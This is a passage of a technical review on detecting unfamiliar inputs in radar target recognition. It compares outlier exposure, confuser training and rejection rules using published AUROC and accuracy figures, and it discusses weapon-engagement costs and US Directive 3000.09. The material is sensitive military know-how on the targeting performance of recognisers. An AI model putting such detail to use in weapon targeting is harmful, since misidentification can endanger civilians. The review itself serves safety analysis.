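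The paper responds to Li and colleagues and describes its finding as complementary to theirs. It also measured a large gap between a classifier that has the true answers and detectors that don't, which supports their main result. But the correction shows that a low AUROC on new classes that resemble known ones doesn't prove a fundamental limit until someone has checked the labels.

*Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) examined the new-class images that its detector accepted as known. Some of the errors on everyday photographs were debatable. For example, the network labelled a picture of a child drinking a glass of milk "ice lolly", apparently because the scene resembled a child eating one. On two specialised sets, one from keyhole surgery and one from almond sorting, most of the selected errors involved either objects that closely resembled a known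 class in shape, texture or colour, or images affected by blur and other recording faults. Only one of the listed almond classes was mostly white, so new white objects were harder to separate from it. Radar images of vehicles are probably closer to these specialised sets than to everyday photographs, because all the objects are of one general type and the sensor records few distinguishing details.

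### Held-out vehicles in radar images

Inkawhich, of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, tested radar detection on inputs ranging from new classes that resemble known ones to pure noise. He first trained a network on about 100,000 unlabelled radar chips to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same chip and dissimilar features for different chips. About 90% of the chips showed ships or ship-like objects, and none showed an MSTAR vehicle. He then froze the network and trained a small classifier on its features, using 1 to 25 labelled images of each of seven MSTAR vehicles. The other three MSTAR vehicles served as the new classes that resemble known ones. He averaged the results over 250 random runs.

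He trained the classifier in two ways. Ordinary training used only the labelled vehicles. Outlier exposure also used the 100,000 unlabelled chips, and trained the classifier to give all seven classes an equal softmax share on them. To get the detection score, he divided the raw scores by 100 to even out the softmax shares, then took the largest share.

The table gives the AUROCs with 25 labelled images per class. The simulated vehicles imitate MSTAR's collection conditions on three different backgrounds.

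| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Three held-out MSTAR vehicles | 81.7% | 84.0% |
| Simulated vehicles, grass | 52.5% | 87.2% |
| Simulated vehicles, medium background | 61.2% | 93.6% |
| Simulated vehicles, roads | 68.3% | 97.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 22.2% | 95.8% |
| Random noise | 21.3% | 99.5% |

With outlier exposure, the held-out vehicles were the hardest to detect and noise the easiest, as one would expect. With ordinary training, the order was reversed, and the classifier usually gave noise a higher score than real vehicles from its own library. Inkawhich called this surprising and left the explanation to later work.

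Outlier exposure raised the AUROC by 78 points on noise but by only 2.3 points on held-out vehicles. A developer who tested it only on noise and digits would conclude that it had solved the problem. The results for simulated vehicles probably also overstate how well outlier exposure detects a new vehicle, because the simulated images differ from the measured ones in how they were made as well as in what they show. The grass background gave the lowest of the three figures, possibly because most public MSTAR images also show grass.

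Additional labelled images improved detection of the held-out vehicles much more than detection of noise or simulated vehicles. With outlier exposure, AUROC for the held-out vehicles rose from 56.0% with one image per class to 67.2% with five, 76.2% with ten and 84.0% with 25. The difference probably arises because a classifier needs only a few examples to distinguish a vehicle from static, but many to learn how much one type of vehicle normally varies.

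Shaya showed that the ground in an MSTAR chip often reveals the class, so even in tests on held-out vehicles, a detector may be responding partly to unfamiliar ground.

### What an AUROC of 84% lets through

An operator needs to know how many unlisted vehicles get past the threshold. An AUROC of 84% doesn't show this, and Inkawhich's table doesn't give the figure. We can estimate it roughly from the AUROC if we assume, for illustration, that the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images follow normal distributions with the same spread. Real scores may not fit this assumption.

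Let d be the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, and let Φ(z) be the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations from its average. Then:

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

Share of unfamiliar images accepted = Φ(1.645 − d)

The number 1.645 sets the threshold, since 95% of a normal distribution lies above the point 1.645 standard deviations below its average. For an AUROC of 84%, d is 1.41. The accepted share is Φ(0.24), or about 59%. The same steps for other values give:

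| AUROC | Distance d | Unfamiliar images accepted when 95% of familiar ones are kept |
|---|---|---|
| 81.7% | 1.28 | 64% |
| 84.0% | 1.41 | 59% |
| 87.2% | 1.61 | 52% |
| 97.3% | 2.73 | 14% |
| 99.5% | 3.64 | 2% |

On these assumptions, a system that accepted 95% of images of known classes would mistake about 59 of every 100 held-out vehicles for a class in its library. Outlier exposure would have prevented only about five of those 59 errors. At an AUROC of 97.3%, the figure for simulated vehicles on roads, the system would make this mistake for about 14 in 100.

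A stricter threshold reduces these errors but also rejects many familiar images. At an AUROC of 84%, a system that accepts only 10% of unfamiliar images would reject about 45% of the familiar ones.

### Known vehicles at a new angle

Inkawhich then asked whether one detector could accept known vehicles in changed conditions and also reject new ones. He compared the scores of known vehicles at 15°, close to the 17° used in training; known vehicles at 30°; and held-out vehicles at 15°. At 15°, the known vehicles scored clearly higher than the held-out ones. At 30°, the known vehicles scored about as low as the held-out vehicles had at 15°, and the two distributions largely overlapped.

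If the overlap were complete, every threshold would accept the same share of both groups, so a threshold strict enough to reject 90% of the held-out vehicles would also reject 90% of the listed vehicles at 30°. The actual overlap was only partial, but Inkawhich still concluded that his design could not both reject the held-out vehicles and accept the listed ones at 30°.

Many of the answers lost at 30° would have been right. In a separate test with four listed classes and 25 images of each, a classifier with outlier exposure correctly identified 81.0% of the vehicles at 30°. The low scores were therefore due much more to the change of angle than to any inability to recognise the vehicles.

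Rainey and colleagues found part of the same pattern with a different score and different networks. The nearest-neighbour detector, set to flag only about 1% of familiar images, flagged most of their listed vehicles at about 30°, every photograph of household objects and every image of noise. They included no unlisted vehicles, so the experiment doesn't show how those would have scored, but the detector could have done little to separate them from the listed vehicles at that angle because it already flagged most of those.

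A better threshold can't fix this, because a single number combines two different kinds of unfamiliarity. Designs that check the viewing angle and the vehicle separately are meant to avoid the problem.

### When outlier exposure helps

Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues had already applied outlier exposure to radar in *Training SAR-ATR Models for Reliable Operation in Open-World Environments* (2021). Their version altered the outliers during training to make them harder for the network, and it nearly doubled detection performance in some settings on the SAMPLE vehicles. The method requires a set of outliers, and Sisti and Bennette compared several ways of getting them for radar and other overhead images in *Open-set recognition for automatic target recognition* (2022).

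Later experiments with photographs showed how much the choice of outliers matters. Wang and colleagues first trained a network on ten classes of small photographs and tested it on six sets of unrelated images. Outlier exposure with 300,000 assorted pictures raised the average AUROC of the maximum logit from 94.4% to 98.6%. With larger photographs and more closely related classes, outlier exposure did worse than ordinary training.

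The larger test included sets of birds, cars and aircraft, in which the listed and new classes were different species or models. Each set had an easy and a hard group of new classes, and the hard group shared more attributes with the listed classes. The table gives the maximum logit's AUROC on the hard groups. One set of outliers was photographs of places, and the other was a large, mixed collection of web photographs.

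| Listed and new classes | Ordinary training | Outliers: places | Outliers: web photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects | 75.1% | 75.6% | 72.6% |
| Birds | 79.3% | 73.8% | 70.3% |
| Cars | 82.2% | 78.7% | 71.3% |
| Aircraft | 82.6% | 79.2% | 66.6% |

Of the four sets, cars and aircraft are the most like a library of vehicle models, and outlier exposure made detection worse on both. Averaged over the easy and hard groups of all four sets, the AUROC was 84.1% with ordinary training, 80.8% when the outliers were places, and 71.1% when they were web photographs.

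Wang and colleagues traced the failure to the distance between the outliers used in training and those in the test. In the small-photograph tests, the nearest match for a test outlier was usually one of the training outliers. In the larger tests it often wasn't, and detection worsened as the distance grew. When they replaced the 300,000 pictures in the small tests with the web photographs, performance no longer matched the original result. This makes it less likely that image size or the number of classes explains the whole difference.

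The dependence on similar outliers fits Inkawhich's small gain on held-out vehicles, since most of his outliers were ships. It doesn't fit his results on handwritten digits, where the ship chips raised the AUROC from 22% to 96% despite looking nothing like digits. Li and colleagues found that using photographs as outliers improved detection on most sets of new classes but not on digits. The effect evidently depends on the sensor, the network and how badly the detector did before, so developers have to test it on their own data.

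Outlier exposure can also reduce accuracy on known objects in changed conditions. Li and colleagues reported a loss of over 10% on known classes under changes such as noise, blur and a different source of photographs. They argue that a network trained to give low confidence on a wide range of images also gives lower confidence on unusual views of known objects. Inkawhich reported a much smaller loss. With four classes and 25 images of each, outlier exposure lowered accuracy at 30° from 82.0% to 81.0%. This may be because he kept the feature network fixed, so the outliers could change only the small classifier on top of it.

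### Training on look-alike vehicles

If outliers work best when they resemble the test objects, a developer should train on unlisted vehicles. Radar engineers use the term "confuser" for an unlisted vehicle that could be mistaken for a target. In *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025) trained networks to name ten vehicles and reject three confusers, then tested the networks on other confusers not used in training. The images came from SAMPLE and from MSTAR data on additional vehicles.

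The detection score is the length of a network's feature vector, the square root of the sum of its squared features. Training pushed this length above 50 for the ten targets and towards zero for the three confusers. A target with a length of 40 incurs a penalty of (50 − 40)² = 100, while a confuser with the same length incurs 40² = 1,600. Training also rewarded the network for assigning confusers equal softmax probabilities for all ten target classes. The method relies on new confusers also having short feature vectors, which training does not guarantee.

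Flynn and colleagues varied how many measured images they added to the simulated training images. They also combined 25 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. In the table's last column, an answer is correct if the system named a target correctly or rejected a confuser.

| Networks | Measured training images | Targets named correctly, without rejection | AUROC, targets against new confusers | All answers correct |
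|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 43.2% | 82.3% | 41.2% |
| 1 | 250 | 86.2% | 91.2% | 71.0% |
| 25, averaged | 0 | 35.2% | 79.7% | 31.6% |
| 25, averaged | 250 | 92.2% | 95.2% | 74.0% |

The 250 measured images raised a single network's AUROC by about nine points, and averaging 25 networks added another four. Without measured images, averaging made both recognition and detection worse.

The best AUROC, 95.2%, is well above Inkawhich's 84.0% for held-out vehicles. The vehicles, training sets and scores all differ, so the 11-point gap doesn't measure the benefit of training on confusers. Under the equal-spread assumption used earlier, a detector with an AUROC of 95.2% would still accept about 24% of new confusers when set to keep 95% of targets.

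The last column better indicates how the system would perform in the field. The averaged networks named 92% of targets correctly when they didn't have to reject anything, but only 74% of all answers were correct when they did. Many new confusers passed the threshold, and the system labeled them as one of two particular targets. An extra network trained to combine the 25 outputs raised the share of correct answers from 74% to 76%. Flynn and colleagues chose the threshold from a curve comparing targets with confusers, but a system in the field would have no scores for confusers it hadn't yet encountered.

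The test was also favourable because the training and test confusers came from the same kind of radar collection, so they differed in little except the vehicle. A developer preparing for a particular region could collect images of the unlisted vehicles most likely to appear there, such as local trucks and other countries' armoured carriers. The published results don't show how well that would work for a vehicle of a very different design.

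### How the choice of vehicles changes the result

The AUROC on held-out vehicles depends heavily on which ones the tester chooses. In *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, Lee and Kim (2024) split the ten MSTAR vehicles in five ways. They used a quarter of the available training images and measured how closely a test image's features correlated with those of the training images.

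| Listed vehicles | Held-out vehicles | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2S1, BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60, BTR-70 | D7, T-62, T-72, ZIL-131, ZSU-23 | 80.7% |
| D7, T-62, T-72, ZIL-131, ZSU-23 | 2S1, BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60, BTR-70 | 65.6% |
| 2S1, BRDM-2, BTR-60, T-62, T-72 | BMP-2, BTR-70, D7, ZIL-131, ZSU-23 | 82.8% |
| The other seven | 2S1, BMP-2, BTR-70 | 86.8% |
| 2S1, BMP-2, BRDM-2 | The other seven | 91.0% |

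The first two rows use the same ten vehicles and almost the same number of training images, but swap the listed and held-out groups. The AUROC fell by 15 points. The swap should have made little difference if detection depended only on how much the two groups looked alike. A more plausible explanation is that the network learns different features from each set of listed vehicles, and some of those features separate the held-out vehicles better.

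The fourth row also shows how an average can hide poor detection of a look-alike. The held-out BTR-70 closely resembles the listed BTR-60, since both are eight-wheeled armoured carriers, yet the AUROC for the three held-out vehicles together was a respectable 86.8%. Separate figures for each vehicle would show whether the detector was mainly missing the BTR-70.

Lee and Kim's remedy is to subtract one image's feature list from another's, which cancels out some of what the images share, such as similar ground. They applied it to several existing scores, including OpenMax, which adds an "unknown" class based on an image's distance from the centre of each listed class. OpenMax's AUROC improved on all five splits. It rose from 61.5% to 87.1% with 2S1, BMP-2 and BTR-70 held out, but only from 61.5% to 65.0% on the difficult second split. On the fifth split, the AUROC rose by 2.5 points, but the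 error rate at the 95% setting also rose, from 34% to 69%.

The amount of training data also mattered here. On the first split, the correlation score's AUROC fell from 92.1% with all the training images to 53.2% with 5% of them (12 to 35 images per vehicle).

### Other proposed remedies

Some developers generate outliers instead of collecting them. In *A Comprehensive Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), Gao, Huang and colleagues created artificial points near the boundaries between classes, added noise to them and trained a radar recogniser to treat them as outliers. They report clear gains over existing methods on several radar datasets. This should help with unlisted vehicles whose features fall at the edges of the listed classes, but it can't help with those whose features fall in the middle of a listed class, because outliers placed there would also train the recogniser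 to reject real members of that class.

Another approach adds a "none of these" class. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Li and colleagues consider this the most natural solution when developers can choose representative examples, but think choosing them is often unrealistic because each new object may be different.

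Li and colleagues also criticise methods that measure disagreement between several networks, because with enough training data all the networks settle on the same answers and disagree less, even about objects they have never seen. The gain that Flynn and colleagues got from 25 networks doesn't contradict this, because they averaged the lengths of the feature lists rather than measuring disagreement, and they had little measured data.

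Models of how common an image is among the training data, such as normalising flows, have a different limitation because they contain no information about unlisted vehicles. Suppose a measurement averages 0 for listed vehicles and 2 for unlisted ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. A perfect model of the listed vehicles gives 1 and −1 the same density, so it can't distinguish between them. But if both groups are equally common, a vehicle measuring 1 is equally likely to be listed or unlisted, while one measuring −1 is about 55 times as likely to be listed as unlisted. Li and colleagues found a similar effect with ImageNet features, where deliberately making a model of the listed classes less accurate improved its detection of new ones.

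Newer methods try to extract more information from the features. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) notes that late in training, a network's features vary mostly in the few directions that separate the listed classes. Those directions dominate an ordinary distance score and hide smaller differences in other directions. The paper's method splits the features into these main directions and the remainder, so an object that matches a listed class in the first part can still stand out in the second. The proof that this separates new classes from listed ones assumes an idealised form of training. *Don't Replace, Complement* measures variation within each class and adds the result to an existing detector, because a score designed only for near new classes usually does worse on distant ones.

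Both methods can detect a difference that isn't reflected in an ordinary score, but only if the network's features still contain it. If the features don't capture the barrel length that distinguishes an unlisted gun from a listed tank, the developer has to retrain the recogniser on images that require it to use barrel length, or use another source of information.

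## Deciding whether a changed condition should trigger rejection

Researchers agree that a recogniser should withhold its answer when an object's class is missing from the library. They disagree about a vehicle from a known class seen in snow or at a steep angle, because the answer may well be right. Some would reject only new classes. Others would reject any wrong answer, whatever the cause, and safety engineers tend to distrust every answer from untested conditions. The table shows what a perfect detector would do under each rule.

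| Input | Recogniser's answer | Reject only new classes | Reject wrong answers | Reject untested conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed tank, tested angle | Right | Release | Release | Release |
| Listed tank, tested angle | Wrong | Release | Reject | Release |
| Listed tank, untested angle | Right | Release | Release | Reject |
| Listed tank, untested angle | Wrong | Release | Reject | Reject |
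| Unlisted truck | Wrong | Reject | Reject | Reject |

### Rejecting only new classes

Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, argue that a detector should respond only to changes that matter for the task. A bed in a kitchen is odd if the task is to name the type of room, but if the task is to name the bed, the kitchen is irrelevant and shouldn't make the classifier less certain. They argue that wanting it to be less certain amounts to preferring a biased model that relies on surroundings to identify objects. By the same reasoning, if a recogniser trained on images of tanks on grass becomes less certain about a T-72 because it stands on sand, it has wrongly learned to use the grass to identify the tank.

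They therefore prefer to handle a changed condition by improving the classifier. They trained networks to predict both what a picture showed and how far it had been rotated, hoping the networks would learn whole shapes instead of textures. Accuracy rose from 95.9% to 96.5% on one set of photographs and from 85.5% to 89.0% on another, and the networks also became better at detecting held-out classes. This method may not carry over to radar, where a network could probably infer the rotation from the shadow's direction.

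Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, agree that rejecting changed conditions contradicts machine learning's main goal of generalising beyond the training data. One of their tests uses a network trained to find COVID-19 in chest X-rays from a single source. They treat X-rays from other hospitals as familiar, since a diagnostic tool that worked in only one hospital would be of little use, and bone X-rays and CT scans as unfamiliar.

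They also designed a score, called SEM, to ignore changes of style:

SEM = log p(features) − log p(style)

The first term measures how common the network's final features are in the training data. The second does the same for simple statistics from the network's first layer, which mostly reflect contrast and texture. Suppose a familiar picture has values of −10 and −4, so its SEM, the first term minus the second, is −6. Odd lighting might lower both terms by 6, which leaves SEM at −6. A new class in ordinary lighting might lower only the first by 6, which gives an SEM of −12. The method assumes that content and style vary independently. A steeper depression angle breaks that assumption, because it changes the target's outline and shadow as well as its texture.

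This position's main weakness is that it describes a classifier that developers don't yet have. Rainey and colleagues reply to Ahmed and Courville that researchers are still working on generalisation, which suggests that sufficiently robust classifiers don't exist. In the official ATRNet-STAR tests, ConvNeXt correctly classified only 16.5% of listed vehicles in new scenes. A perfect new-class detector would have released all of ConvNeXt's answers for these vehicles, including the 83.5% that were wrong.

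### Rejecting wrong answers, whatever the cause

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification*, point out that most papers on detection aim to catch a classifier's mistakes but test something else. The usual test labels each image as familiar or unfamiliar without checking the classifier's answer. They imagine a classifier that separates apes from bears and is shown a kind of ape missing from its training pictures. Researchers can check whether the classifier called it an ape even if they disagree about whether the picture is an outlier.

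They recommend grading the classifier and the detector together by the error rate among released answers, averaged over all possible thresholds. This average is called the AURC (area under the risk-coverage curve), and lower is better. For the ten invented images from the first section, releasing only the highest-scoring image gives an error rate of 0%, releasing the top three gives 33%, and releasing all ten gives 30%. The average over all ten steps is 17.4%. If the three wrong answers had the lowest scores, the average would be 6.5%. Under this measure, the two listed vehicles at a steeper angle count as successes when the system releases them, because the recogniser named them correctly.

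This measure also rewards improvements to the classifier, which partly addresses Ahmed and Courville's concern. Jaeger and colleagues compared ConfidNet, an extra network trained to predict whether an answer is right, with a method that runs the classifier 50 times with random parts switched off and averages the results. ConfidNet was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. But the averaging method made the classifier more accurate, and on photographs in 100 classes it had the better AURC, 6.7% against 7.3%. Across their tests, as in the ImageNet-OOD experiments, no newer score beat the softmax baseline overall.

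In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images by using the known labels to reject every unfamiliar image and accept every familiar one. They tested it with two networks and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Even when those images showed new classes, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because it accepted familiar images that the network misclassified. With changed conditions, it missed a larger share of errors and also rejected many correct answers. Guérin and colleagues describe the missed errors as a loss of safety and the rejected correct answers as a loss of availability, the system's readiness to do its job.

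The share of errors that a new-class detector catches depends on how common new classes are. Suppose a recogniser misnames 6% of listed vehicles and every unlisted one. With 1,000 listed and 1,000 unlisted vehicles, the recogniser makes 1,060 errors, and a perfect new-class detector catches 1,000 of them, or 94%. With 950 listed and 50 unlisted vehicles, the recogniser makes 107 errors, and the detector catches 50, or 47%.

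Changed conditions also have no natural boundary between familiar and unfamiliar. When Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs in steps, one network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. Any cutoff for "too bright" would be arbitrary, and a cutoff at the first step would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one at that brightness. Checking each answer against the true class avoids the need for a cutoff.

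In the field, however, nobody knows the true class, so the system must use a score to estimate whether its answer is right. Confidence can be a poor guide. For example, Li and colleagues found a network labelling dogs as trucks, and a US Air Force recogniser reported 90% confidence but was right about 25% of the time. Rejecting wrong answers is a sensible goal, but a threshold that works in tested conditions may fail in others.

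### Rejecting untested conditions

Safety engineers start from what a developer can demonstrate. Hodge and colleagues describe the safety case, a documented set of evidence and arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The system's guarantees apply only under the conditions it was designed for. The recogniser may still be accurate in other conditions, but nobody has evidence that it is.

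Accuracy in one condition is weak evidence of accuracy in another. Two of Rainey and colleagues' networks named 81% and 82% of vehicles correctly in measured radar images at about 17°. At about 30°, one named 67.5% correctly and the other 44.7%. A tester with only the 17° results would have had no reason to prefer either network.

Anthony and colleagues take a similar view of certain marks on medical images. Ink on the skin doesn't change whether a lesion is malignant, but purple and black ink lowered accuracy enough for them to conclude that a detector should flag images containing it. They also note that a hospital's records show when an image comes from a new device or site, but not when it contains ink, so software has to find the ink in the image. Netting over a tank would also have to be detected this way. But they recommend flagging ink because it measurably lowered accuracy, so their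 argument supports rejecting likely errors at least as much as rejecting everything untested.

In practice, it is hard to decide which conditions count as tested. Testing every combination of scene, depression angle, band and polarisation in ATRNet-STAR would mean 160 separate tests, none of them in rain or snow. Guérin and colleagues cite work showing that even ordinary test photographs lie outside the range spanned by the training photographs, so a strict enough rule would reject everything. A tester has to decide which differences matter, for example a 15° change of angle but not a 1° change.

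Staying within tested conditions doesn't prevent errors either. Hodge and colleagues describe gaps inside the region a model is supposed to have learned. For example, a traffic-sign reader may fail on a particular sign because its developers chose the training settings with the best overall score, and those settings worked poorly for that sign. A system that checks only whether conditions have changed would not reject the wrong answer.

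### Fifty networks and a steeper angle

Rainey and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar radar images are the ones a recogniser gets wrong. They trained 50 copies of one network, each with different random starting weights, on 806 simulated images of the ten SAMPLE vehicles. They added very strong random noise to every training image because networks trained without it correctly identified at most 26% of the vehicles in measured images.

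The detector used the nearest-neighbour score, computed on features scaled to length 1. Its reference set was a large group of noisy simulated images, and its threshold accepted 99% of them.

The researchers chose four of the 50 networks, labelled A to D, to cover the range of accuracy on measured images at 17°. The table gives the lowest and highest figures among the four.

| Test images | Flagged as outliers | Named correctly |
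|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise | 1.3% to 1.6% | 94% to 96% |
| Simulated, unaltered | 48% to 92% | 91% to 99% |
| Measured, familiar angles | 16% to 32% | 69% to 87% |
| Measured, about 30° | 82% to 96% | 26% to 81% |

The most striking results are in the second row, for the unaltered images, which have no added noise. The detector flagged about half of them with one network and about nine-tenths with two others, but every network classified more than 90% of them correctly. The noise in the training images was probably so strong that clean images were unusual by comparison. The high accuracy is less surprising, since the networks had trained on noisy copies of 806 of the 1,345 images.

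The detector flagged far fewer of the measured images at familiar angles, even though the networks were less accurate on them. A tester who used the share of outliers to predict accuracy would have ranked these two sets in the wrong order.

The test has 114 images of two listed vehicles at about 30°. The next table shows what would happen if a system rejected every flagged image.

| Network | Images rejected | Right answers lost | Wrong answers stopped | Right answers released | Wrong answers released |
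|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 25 | 75 | 5 | 9 |
| B | 101 | 69 | 32 | 8 | 5 |
| C | 93 | 36 | 57 | 15 | 6 |
| D | 109 | 87 | 22 | 5 | 0 |

Networks A and D have similar rejection rates, but rejection is far more useful with A, where it stops three wrong answers for every right one it discards. With D, it discards four right answers for every wrong one it stops, and leaves the operator with five identifications instead of 92. The detector's output doesn't show this difference, so someone has to measure accuracy at 30° to find it.

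The sample is small, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between A and D. If the images were independent, the usual margin of error would be about 9 points either side of A's 25% accuracy on flagged images and about 8 points either side of D's 80%. The true margins are wider because images of the same two vehicles from neighbouring directions are not fully independent. The figures for accepted images are much weaker evidence. All five of D's accepted images were classified correctly, but a network with only 55% accuracy would still get five out of five in about one test in 20.

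Across all 50 networks, average accuracy at 30° ranged from 10.5% to 95.6%, and a network's accuracy had almost no correlation with the share of images its detector accepted (0.02). At familiar angles, the correlation for measured images was statistically significant but modest (0.36).

The score did carry some information about individual images at familiar angles. All four networks were less accurate on flagged measured images than on accepted ones:

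| Network | Accuracy on accepted images | Accuracy on flagged images | Share of all errors that were flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76.3% | 52.2% | 47% |
| B | 84.7% | 68.6% | 47% |
| C | 82.8% | 72.3% | 23% |
| D | 91.7% | 77.8% | 56% |

Most flagged answers were still right. With network D, rejecting the 432 flagged images would have stopped 96 errors and discarded 336 correct identifications. A flag on one of these images is a reason to check the answer, but weak evidence that it is wrong.

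Rainey and colleagues conclude that their detector is not a good substitute for measuring performance. They tested one type of network and report one type of detector, so another detector might do better. Their results still seriously weaken the case for rejecting every unfamiliar image on the assumption that it will be misclassified. They weaken the case for a rule based on recorded conditions less, because a tester could measure each network at 30° and then decide whether to allow its use at that angle.

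### Comparing the costs

Whether network D should release its answers at 30° depends on what the mistakes cost. Let W be the cost of releasing a wrong name, R the cost of refusing a right one, and A the cost of the operator's attention each time the system rejects an image. If an answer is right with probability p, releasing it costs (1 − p)W on average and rejecting it costs pR + A. Rejection is cheaper when:

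p < (W − A) / (W + R)

For a weapon, the penalty might be 100 units for a wrong name, 10 for rejecting a right one and 1 for an alert. The system should then reject any answer less than 90% likely to be right, which includes its answers for the flagged images of both A and D. For software that sorts pictures for later study, the penalties might be 2, 1 and 0.5. The cut-off then falls to 50%, so the system should release the answers for D and reject those for A. These penalties are invented, but they show how two users of the same recogniser could reasonably set different rules for the same angle.

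The formula also shows where the three positions differ. For a new class, p is zero, so rejection is better whenever a wrong name does more harm than an alert. For a tested condition, p comes from the test results, but for an untested one p is unknown, and a cautious user will assume a low value until someone measures it.

Labeling an unlisted civilian vehicle as a target is usually the most serious error, since it could lead someone to attack civilians. Tests of changed conditions can't show how often this happens, because they contain only listed vehicles. If a network is right about 80% of listed vehicles at 30° but a quarter of the vehicles in the area are unlisted, only 60% of its answers will be right. Even high overall accuracy may not be enough if the errors include civilian trucks labeled as tanks. Confusing a T-62 with a T-72 may matter much less, so using a single value of W for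 all errors can be misleading.

Rejecting a correct identification can also lead to deaths. If a system protecting a base rejects its correct identification of an approaching armoured vehicle, the defenders may lose time they need. The harm is smaller when an analyst has hours to study the image. It also depends on how often the condition occurs, since a recogniser that rejects images taken in snow may be useless for a whole winter.

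Needless alerts distract the operator from important ones. Suppose a system receives 900 images of listed vehicles in usual conditions, 80 of listed vehicles at a steep angle and 20 of unlisted vehicles. Its detector rejects 5% of the first group, 90% of the second and 41% of the third, rates roughly in line with the radar results so far. The operator gets 125 alerts, of which 117 (45 + 72) concern listed vehicles and only 8 concern unlisted ones. The other 12 unlisted vehicles raise no alert. After dozens of alerts about listed vehicles, an operator may start approving alerts with little thought.

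A detector that ignored the angle would reject only about four of the 80 steep images, cutting the total to 57 alerts, but it would let through most of the wrong names at that angle. A better way to reduce the burden may be to issue one notice about the condition instead of one alert per image. Guérin and colleagues mention a suitable definition, which counts a whole set of images as unfamiliar if accuracy on it falls below a limit the user sets. An operator could then learn once, at the start of a flight, that accuracy at 30° is below the limit.

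### What a rejection can lead to

The drawbacks of a rejection also depend on what happens next. Yang, Zhou and Liu assume the simplest arrangement, in which a person takes over the decision. Ahmed and Courville give the example of a website that identifies species from photographs and should refer a possible new species to an expert. Human review works well when an expert can still identify the object from the image, as with a known tank at an odd angle. It can't help much when netting hides the features that identify the vehicle, and the reviewer may be tempted to accept the recogniser's suggestion.

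More sensing can solve that problem if time and safety allow. An aircraft could take another image from an angle at which the recogniser has tested well, or an operator could use another type of sensor. A second radar image from the same angle would probably add little, since the condition that caused the rejection would still be there. A better view of an unlisted vehicle may help a person identify it, but the recogniser would still have no correct label for it.

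If neither is possible, a weapon can hold fire. This prevents the worst outcome of a wrong name but loses all the benefit of a right one. Hodge and colleagues recommend settling such matters before deployment, in a plan that specifies the immediate response to an alert, how to assess its impact and how to correct the cause. For a changed condition, the correction might be to test the recogniser under that condition and then allow the condition. For a new class, it would be to add the class to the library.

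### US weapons policy on untested conditions

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Its policy section doesn't set a minimum accuracy for target recognition, but several of the directive's rules are relevant to untested conditions.

The directive requires a weapon to keep each engagement within limits of time and area and within "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", consistent with what its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing, which are two of the responses to rejection described above. Scharre (2023), a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, notes that the previous version of the directive limited only the duration of an engagement. The new wording adds geography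 and allows for other constraints, which could presumably include weather or viewing angle.

The directive also covers changes between missions. Most autonomous weapons, meaning those that can select and attack targets without further operator input, need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. A modified version needs both approvals again if its intended environment or targets are "substantially" different, enough to fall outside the earlier approval. The rule treats new surroundings and new targets alike, so moving a weapon from desert to forest could require a fresh review even if its class library stayed the same. The policy section doesn't define "substantially", and because the rule concerns intended environments, it wouldn't by itself stop a weapon that encountered unexpected snow.

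For unplanned changes, the Department of Defense requires monitoring to identify when a new operational environment calls for more testing. It has also adopted the principle that military AI should have explicit, well-defined uses and that testing should cover those uses throughout the system's life. The Defense Innovation Board's earlier proposal, *DIB AI Principles supporting document*, referred to a "domain of use" and to testing for "robustness", where the adopted version has "uses" and "effectiveness". The earlier wording fits changed conditions better, because a domain can include terrain and weather as well as a task.

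Together, these rules come closest to the safety engineers' position, but they don't ban every untested condition. They require testing in realistic environments to "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected. Scharre points out that the previous version used the stricter word "ensure". The new phrase leaves officials to judge how much evidence is enough.

The rule on ending an engagement also works only if a person or system detects that conditions have changed. A weapon can compare its position with a map and its depression angle with the range of angles tested, but it needs another way to recognise snow, netting or an unlisted truck. Recognition software that only sorts images for analysts appears to fall outside these rules, because the directive covers only weapons, even if an analyst later uses the software's output to choose a target.

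## Building and testing separate checks for conditions and classes

One detection score can't show whether a vehicle is missing from the library or just seen in unusual conditions. A developer can instead check conditions and class separately, starting by comparing the conditions with what the sensor records about each image, then using a detection score only to judge the class. The sensor records only some conditions, so the developer also needs a score that depends less on appearance and a test that covers each combination of class and condition.

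### Checking the recorded conditions

For each class the vehicle might belong to, Shaya proposes calculating the gap between the image's recorded depression angle and the nearest depression angle among the library's training images of that class. If the gap is large, the system would send the image to an analyst. The recogniser stays the same, and the developer only has to list the angles the library holds for each class.

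Suppose the library has images of the T-72 at 15°, 30° and 45° but of the BTR-70 only at 15°, and a new image is taken at 45°. The gap to the nearest library image is 0° for the T-72 and 30° for the BTR-70. If the recogniser labels the new image "BTR-70", the software refers it to an analyst. If the label is "T-72" and the software checks only that class, it finds no gap and releases the answer, even though the vehicle could be a BTR-70 at an angle missing from its training images.

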